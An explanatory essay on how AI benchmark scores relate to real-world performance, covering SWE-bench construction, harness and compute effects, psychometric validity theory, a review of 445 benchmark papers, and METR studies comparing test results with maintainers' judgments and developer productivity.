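# Building AI Benchmarks That Predict Real-World Performance Without Overstating It

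## What does a benchmark score say about the real world?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Some benchmarks resemble school exams. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Others give the AI system a piece of work, such as fixing a bug in a program or preparing a spreadsheet for a client. Developers publish scores when they release a model, companies consult them when they choose one, and researchers use them to track how fast the technology is improving. These readers treat the score as a forecast of how the system will do on work that is not in any test.

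### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from ordinary records of software maintenance on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user files an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. Careful programmers add tests, small programs that run the code and check what it does.

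Suppose the bug is a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. This invented example comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The programmer who fixes the bug writes two tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. Both fail on the old code and pass on the new code. To turn this fix into a benchmark task, the builders restore the project to its state just before the fix, keep the text of the issue, and withhold the fix and its tests.

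The model receives the issue and a snapshot of the project. In SWE-bench, the issue averages 195 words and the project about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The human fixes changed about 33 of those lines. The model returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests. The tests that used to fail must now pass, and a median of 51 further tests check that everything else still works. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked by hand, Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that later benchmarks apply the same method to Java and to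 bugs in visual interfaces.

Most benchmarks of practical work have the same parts. The *task* is the issue and the conditions for success. The *environment* is the computer system where the attempt takes place, here one with the old version of the project installed. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies instructions and tools for reading files and running commands, and it ends the attempt when the budget runs out. The *grader* determines whether the attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench the grader is a program, but it can also be a person or another model.

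The last part is the *scoring rule*, which turns many verdicts into one number. The choice of rule matters because a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone who runs a customer-service desk needs the 42% figure, while a programmer who can easily discard bad attempts may be content with the 98%.

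### A score belongs to a model, a harness and a budget

Leaderboards usually list scores by model name, which leaves out much of what produced them, including the harness the model ran in. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard harness and almost ten points less in Claude Code. The older model therefore led by nine points in the standard harness but trailed by more than thirty in Claude Code. The benchmark's builders were unsure why, but they suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models had hindered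 a stronger one.

Effects are usually smaller than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A score also depends on the computing resources a model is given, which few people would think to report. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical jobs at the command line, and varied only the computing resources. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest settings. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could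 install large packages and run heavy test suites, and it solved tasks it had not solved before. The engineers advise scepticism about any lead below 3 percentage points unless the setups match.

Of the resources a model uses, buyers notice time most. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A score reported with the time per task is much more useful than the score alone.

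### From a score to a saving

Take a model that passes 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in a known harness and on a known budget. A manager might conclude that it can fix 60% of the firm's bugs, and then multiply by salaries to get a saving. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic of such conclusions in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

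Here $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the inference somebody wants to draw, and $A$ is whatever else must be true for $I$ to follow. The manager draws three inferences, and each needs its own $A$.

The most modest of them runs from "passed 60% of these tasks" to "would pass about 60% of other tasks of this kind". Statisticians have a full account of this step. The measured error is an average over the evaluation set $D_e$, and the quantity of interest is the expected error on a fresh case from the same population:

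$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i) \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the model in the example has a measured error of 0.4. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for using measured error to estimate expected error across a population: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from that one population, and there must be enough cases.

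Making a benchmark large enough is the easier condition to meet. For 500 independent tasks and a 60% pass rate, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies within about 4 points of the score. It is harder to keep the tasks independent of the model, because its training data may contain test questions, answers or close variants, a problem called contamination. OpenAI gave contamination as a reason to move to another benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The usual defence is a held-out set of tasks, which the builders keep secret so that nobody can train or tune a model on them.

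Readers of scores most often forget the condition about the population. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, that changed the tests, and whose tests ran and went from failing to passing. About one in forty met all these criteria. Many of the rest were not bug fixes, but the filter still limits the score to well-tested problems in well-maintained Python projects that a programmer has already solved. A firm's open bugs may not be like these. The selection also favours work that AI does well, since METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify.

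Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued on the organisation's podcast that, short of outright cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks, and that problems arise only when people extrapolate further. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that it is very hard to say what counts as similar. Both seem right, but Adamczewski's point matters more to the manager, who can't tell from the score whether the firm's code is similar enough to the benchmark's tasks.

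Passing a benchmark's grader does not guarantee that the work is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Roughly half of those that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without knowing who had written what, the maintainers also accepted only 68% of human fixes that the projects had already merged. Without this human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, the reviewers' strictness would have looked like a fault in the models. METR divided the models' merge rate by the baseline to adjust for this, and the result was still 24 percentage points below their test score. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, unlike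 most human programmers.

Then comes money. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI of office tasks in 44 occupations, worked this step out in minutes. Let $H$ be the time an expert needs for a task, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time an expert needs to review the model's output, and $w$ the share of tasks on which expert graders prefer the model's output to a human's. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the output falls short, the expected time is

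$$\mathbb{E}[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, and its $w$ was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed-up from a factor of 90 to 1.12. For the weaker GPT-4o, the factor was 0.87, so an expert who tried it first would have lost time.

The formula also shows how much time better models could save. With GPT-5's speed, the expert starts saving time once $w$ passes 28%. But a model that won every comparison would still make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking the work. Past a certain point, the saving depends on how quickly people can review the work, or on whether they are willing to risk not reviewing it.

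These figures could err in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues count every lost comparison as work to redo, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losses "acceptable but subpar". But they also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and about 3% of the ratings of those losses were "catastrophic". Their tasks are also fully specified. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In a firm, someone has to supply that context, and the formula doesn't account for that work.

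Stronger models have not closed the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a follow-up with six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

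### Which model, how often, and to what effect

A score can predict one thing well and another badly. Different readers want to know which of two models is better, how often a model will succeed, or what will change once people use it.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a benchmark. If a lenient grader doubles every model's score, the order stays right even though every success rate is wrong by a factor of two. This is why METR could find a large gap between test results and maintainers' judgments and still accept benchmarks for comparing models. But a ranking holds for only one kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index and three points behind it on software engineering. Rankings are also the first thing lost when a benchmark saturates, which happens when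 leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark can still support a claim about success rates, namely that the models can now do tasks of that kind.

How an AI tool affects people's work depends on things that no set of tasks contains, such as which jobs they give it, how long they spend checking its output, and how fast they work without it. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. At the time, the best models resolved 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These results are compatible because the benchmark measures how many tasks a model resolves, while METR measured how quickly developers worked.

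### Scores that are too low

The errors described so far mostly inflate scores, but a score can also understate ability. One cause is weak elicitation, or too little effort on the prompts, tools and budget that bring out a model's best performance. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to inspect its own documents before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 points. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at producing a benchmark's required data format may appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Technical failures can also lower scores. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return errors or cut answers short, and an evaluator who does not catch this will record a wrong answer.

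Broken tasks are the other main cause of understated scores. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% after the builders corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth whose dataset was no longer online. The automatic grader had, for example, rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that nobody noticed these faults when the best systems scored around 20%, because such faults surface only when a system is good enough to reach the right answer. They therefore account for a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

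A benchmark can be both too strict and too lenient. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests from a pull request can reject a different but valid repair because they were written to check one specific change. The same tests also accept patches that a maintainer would reject. In a small study of SWE-bench Verified, METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected repair in only 1 of 27 issues, far too few to offset the half of passing patches that the maintainers rejected.

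## How is a benchmark shown to be valid?

A manager who uses a SWE-bench score to estimate savings must make assumptions that the score alone cannot establish. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because they cannot observe these traits directly to check the result. They use "validity" to mean the strength of the case for a given interpretation of a score, and researchers who study AI benchmarks have borrowed the term and most of the theory behind it.

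### Where the theory comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), set out the theory behind the committee's main innovation. Testers could already defend a test in two ways. They could show that its scores predicted an outcome they cared about. For example, a test with blocks may predict how well people will do a job, even though the employer doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks. Or testers could show that the questions were a fair sample of everything they wanted to test. Neither defence works for something like anxiety, because no single outcome settles how anxious a person is and nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviour to sample from. Cronbach and Meehl called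 such an attribute a construct.

Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test needs no further defence as a way of predicting sweat. But if someone says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, so the investigator needs more results. The scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. They hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. Each result checks one link in what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory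 or the experiment.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support some inferences and not others, so no test is valid in general.

Four decades later, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it. Messick warned that a test may leave out important parts of the construct, or that something other than the construct may affect the scores. This second fault can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because of its wording, or too easy, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. Similarly, fussy output formats can make an AI benchmark too hard, and contamination can make it too easy. Whether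 a requirement is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support, though. If a job requires reading, the test should too, and if a firm's software accepts only one data format, a model that cannot produce it should lose marks.

Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The objection seems right for benchmarks. A score may accurately measure how well a model fixes bugs and still be a poor reason to lay off programmers, and improving the tasks would not change that.

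Kane, another measurement theorist, turned validation into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score writes out the whole argument from the test responses to the conclusion, states the assumption behind each step, and then looks for evidence on each assumption. The manager would have to do this for every step from the score to the saving. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this procedure to benchmarks and end by narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. They contrast it with a rival account from Borsboom and colleagues, in which validity belongs to the test itself and requires that the attribute cause the scores. This standard is much harder to meet, because validating a reasoning benchmark would first require showing that language models have something called reasoning and that it produces their right answers.

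### Does competition mathematics measure reasoning?

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes different kinds of validity, each of which needs its own evidence. It illustrates them with the example of a developer who concludes that a model can reason because it solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students.

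*Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks cover everything the claim is about. To establish it, a builder defines the full range of relevant tasks, samples from it systematically, and asks experts what is missing. Olympiad problems cover Olympiad mathematics well, but they barely test other parts of reasoning, such as common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Coverage can be incomplete even within mathematics. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of the AIME, a competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score is poor evidence of how well a model handles calculations with harder numbers.

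*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome measured outside the benchmark. Psychologists group it under criterion validity, along with agreement between a test and an accepted standard measured at the same time. The usual evidence is a correlation between the score and the outcome across many models. It is hard to choose that outcome for "reasoning". A researcher could check whether Olympiad scores predict the quality of legal arguments or medical diagnoses, but each check would cover only one consequence of reasoning ability. Lee's comparison of leading models showed that even performance in software engineering and mathematics can diverge. Such studies don't work on a saturated benchmark, because the models' scores hardly differ.

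*Convergent validity* is agreement with other tests of the same ability, preferably tests that work differently. *Discriminant validity* is weaker agreement with tests of other abilities. The developer would have to show that Olympiad scores track results from logic puzzles or expert interviews more closely than results from history trivia. Agreement alone is weak evidence in AI, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 tests as different as sarcasm detection and Boolean logic.

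Cronbach and Meehl use the square of a correlation, which is the share of variance that two measures have in common, to make a rough estimate of how much of a test's variance is irrelevant. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant. Similarly, an Olympiad benchmark that correlated 0.64 with a trivia quiz would share about 41% of its variance with something few people would call reasoning.

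*Ecological validity* is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of real use, and it is assessed by comparing the test with records of that use. An Olympiad problem is complete, has a solution, and contains no irrelevant material. A business decision that someone asks a model to think through may be missing information, have no solution, or include irrelevant details. However, a test can predict performance without resembling real use. The employer's block test looks nothing like the job it predicts. Resemblance also does not guarantee accurate prediction. Messick warns that realistic simulations contain contextual clues, which may help people succeed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

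Salaudeen and colleagues think it is reasonable to conclude from the same scores that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, a more modest claim, because Olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques. Contestants actually need only school mathematics, so even this claim is less certain than it seems. But anyone can test it in an afternoon by giving the model the textbook questions, whereas no such test exists for "reasoning".

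### What the papers behind 445 benchmarks report

Benchmark builders rarely supply this evidence. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers presented up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability being measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

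About 22% of the papers did not define what they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% defined a contested concept, such as harmlessness. The builders of 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from data that was easy to obtain, a practice called convenience sampling. Another 27.0% did so for some of their tasks, although the paper reporting these figures elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total for both groups. Only 16.0% used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare models.

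The missing statistics are the least excusable of these faults and the easiest to repair. The standard error of a pass rate takes one line of arithmetic, which anyone who knows the score and the number of independent tasks can do later. A missing definition is worse, because readers cannot tell whether the tasks cover what the benchmark is meant to measure, and two of them may draw opposite conclusions from the same score without either being wrong.

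Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers they reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, that figure includes 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers, about 5% of all those reviewed, compared benchmark scores with results from a more realistic setting, as one would by checking a model's medical exam score against how well it supports doctors. A realistic benchmark may well predict real performance better, but that is a hypothesis, and only these 23 papers went some way towards testing it.

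The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when a second reviewer coded 46 of them, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, including some of the best known. It counts only what papers report, so a benchmark may be valid even if its builders offered no evidence of it. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for builders, and suggest that builders include it as an appendix to their papers, with a reason for every item they skip.

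### Matching the evidence to the claim

Few builders have the resources to gather every kind of evidence, and most users don't need all of it. For Salaudeen and colleagues, the evidence needed depends on the claim. They distinguish criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, from constructs, which can't, such as mathematical reasoning. Whoever makes a claim then asks whether it is about a criterion or a construct, and whether the benchmark measured that same thing.

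Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions that includes the GPQA Diamond subset. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) noted that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.5 listed a GPQA score of 87% under the heading "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel pointed out that one reader might take this to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework.

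The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark measures this ability directly, so the developer has to show only that the questions cover those fields and that the result holds in other settings. GPQA covers the fields fairly well, because experts wrote the questions and experts answer them much better than non-experts, although some subfields may be missing.

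A claim about scientific questions in general concerns a different criterion, so it also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on questions outside the benchmark, such as a correlation with exam scores from real graduate programmes. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

"Reasoning" is a construct, and they require every kind of evidence for it, including some way to tell reasoning from knowledge. GPQA's builders provided some of this evidence by testing non-experts who could search the web, since questions that such people still get wrong require more than looking things up. But expert knowledge would also explain why experts scored higher, and no one had compared GPQA scores with other tests of reasoning. Reuel calls the jump from a GPQA score to the label "reasoning" "way too broad".

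Under this framework, the claim that a model will fix the firm's bugs concerns a criterion, so the manager does not need to settle whether the model has "coding ability". The manager still needs evidence that SWE-bench scores predict success on bugs like the firm's, and a trial on a few dozen of those bugs would provide better evidence than any theory.

Salaudeen and colleagues let the people who bear the risk decide how strong the evidence must be. They advise setting the acceptable risk in advance and requiring stronger evidence where mistakes do more harm, so the same evidence for a claim about reasoning may be enough for a puzzle game but not for medical triage. A bigger weakness is that validating a claim through a construct depends on a nomological network, and they acknowledge that nobody has drawn one up for AI. Their example network describes human intelligence, and they caution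 that it may not fit machines.

### Estimating abilities from thousands of models

Part of such a network might come from data. Psychologists use factor analysis to infer a few hidden abilities from the correlations among many tests. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of those abilities plus an error specific to the test. Ilić and Gignac applied it to language models and found a single dominant factor, which they named "artificial general ability". In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or adjustable values.

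Computer scientists have long used size to predict scores. Some of them also extract abilities from benchmark results, but with a method, principal component analysis, that makes no allowance for errors peculiar to one test. Kearns combined the two traditions. In slightly simplified notation, the combined model is

$$\mathbf{f}_j = \mathbf{w}\log n_j + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_j \qquad\qquad \mathbf{b}'_j = \mathbf{L}\,\mathbf{f}_j + \mathbf{e}_j$$

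$n_j$ is the number of parameters in language model $j$, and $\mathbf{f}_j$ lists its abilities. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ give how fast each ability grows with size, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_j$ is the part of the abilities that size does not explain. In the second equation, $\mathbf{L}$ gives how much each test depends on each ability, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ holds errors specific to individual tests, such as those caused by a confusing format. The scores $\mathbf{b}'_j$ are rescaled versions of $\log\frac{b-c}{1-b}$, where $b$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. This lets ability keep rising while the raw score levels off near 100%. The central assumption is that size affects scores only through abilities.

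Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. The combined model instead produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as semantic intuition, and the smallest as multi-step reasoning. Kearns concludes that the general ability reported in earlier work was an illusion created by size.

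That conclusion goes further than the results. Kearns also fitted a version with the rescaled scores but no information about size, and the dominant factor vanished there too, leaving shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have removed it. Size also explained only about half of the variation in the original dominant factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

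In the thesis, Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one of the 19 tests at a time and estimating each language model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing test to work out how they depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model and 1.47 for the abilities from principal component analysis. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single test. Predictions from size alone were far worse, with an error of 3.56, and they remain far worse without that test.

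So a language model's results on other tests help predict its result on a new test beyond what its size predicts, whichever way one extracts the abilities. This is modest support for general constructs, but a serious limit is that all 19 tests are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection. Kearns admits that they bear little resemblance to real situations. The method also requires the size of each language model, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

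### Should anyone claim that a model can reason?

With evidence this thin, builders could stop claiming to measure abstract abilities and report only how often a model succeeds at a certain kind of task. This idea dates back to at least 1950, when the psychologist Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to say that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues are sympathetic to a milder version. If Olympiad scores reliably predicted success in linear algebra, they would be useful for that purpose even if nobody knew what ability they reflected. Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they doubt claims that extend the result to logical reasoning.

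The reply is that people need to predict things nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl had in mind a counsellor who must forecast how a client will behave in a situation for which no correlation has been measured. Kearns makes the same point about AI, arguing that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on a particular benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes. The law also relies on an abstract category. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act attaches extra obligations to models with "high impact capabilities" and names benchmarks among the means of identifying them, so somebody has to connect scores with capabilities.

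Kearns's example also shows the danger, because filing taxes takes knowledge of the rules and the sense to ask for a missing receipt, and a system could be excellent at mathematics but lack both.

Narrow claims also rely on abstraction, because "tasks of this kind" is itself an abstraction. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a personality scale developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors called them "not shy". We can't predict from a list of these groups who else will score high, and any phrase that covers them all is already a theory. Adamczewski's doubt about "similar" tasks is the same problem in AI. A manager who judges that the firm's bugs are like those in SWE-bench is relying on a theory of what makes bugs hard, probably without noticing.

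Whether to use a construct should therefore depend on whether the outcome can be measured directly. A firm that knows what work it wants done can measure success at that work without measuring reasoning. A regulator, or a developer releasing a model for uses nobody has thought of yet, cannot do this and needs constructs. In that case Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the test measures the construct, and they give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviour than to many predictions about similar behaviour. "Reasoning" has not met that standard, so for now the accurate label for a GPQA score is "graduate-level multiple-choice science".

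Developers could test a benchmark's validity more conclusively than psychologists could test an exam's. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction that the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen drew between two kinds of coaching. Coaching that improves a pupil's work in school leaves the test valid, while coaching that improves only the test score shows that the test is a poor measure. Schools can rarely run that experiment cleanly, but a developer can train one copy of a model on competition mathematics, leave another copy alone, and see whether the trained copy also gets better at reviewing contracts and diagnosing patients.

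## How well have benchmark scores predicted real results?

Only 23 of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared scores with results from a more realistic setting, so most of the evidence on prediction comes from people who did not build the benchmark. These outside studies are few, and most cover programming. Scores have generally overstated how much useful work the models would do, but the size of the error depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a result.

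### Patches that passed the tests

METR's study of AI-written patches is the cleanest comparison because it changed only the grader. METR took existing attempts by five models (four versions of Claude, and GPT-5) at SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked four people who maintain the projects to judge them. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that had passed the tests, 31 that had failed, and 47 of the original human fixes.

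Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. The average gap between the tests and the maintainers was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. If $A$ is the average pass rate on the tests and $M$ is the average merge rate, then

$$A - M = 34.9 \qquad\qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $M \approx 22.7$ and therefore $A \approx 57.6$. So the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and the maintainers would have merged about 23%. Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 to allow for strict reviewers gives 33.4, which is 24.2 points below 57.6. Someone who expected these models to resolve 58% of issues should therefore have expected about 33%.

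The gap looks real, but its size is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 patches. The baseline's standard error is $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32/47}$, or nearly 7 points, which METR's published error margins leave out. If the true acceptance rate for human fixes were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because a real reviewer would demand those tests.

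The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem even though they had passed the tests. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

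These reasons matter for extrapolation because some problems are easier to fix than others. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and conventions, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. A firm might close part of the gap in a week by writing down its conventions, but that would not fix patches that don't work.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the gap appeared to be narrowing. METR also says its main result is limited because it studied one benchmark and one harness, the issues were old, and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on.

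### Programmers with and without AI

Even a patch that deserves merging saves no time if the programmer could have written it faster alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this directly in METR's first randomised trial of AI tools. Sixteen developers listed real issues from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. The outcome was

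$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

so that −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

The developers predicted −24%. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%. Over 246 issues the result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The developers took longer when they could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the issues in the AI group were somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrects for this.)

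Becker and colleagues think the slowdown probably came from factors that a SWE-bench score doesn't measure. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and depended on unwritten conventions. The slowdown was also larger on issues the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from their result, and say AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

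Better AI tools have since made the experiment harder to run. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up that eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimate was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had taken part before and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 newcomers. METR calls these figures very weak evidence for the size of any improvement, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

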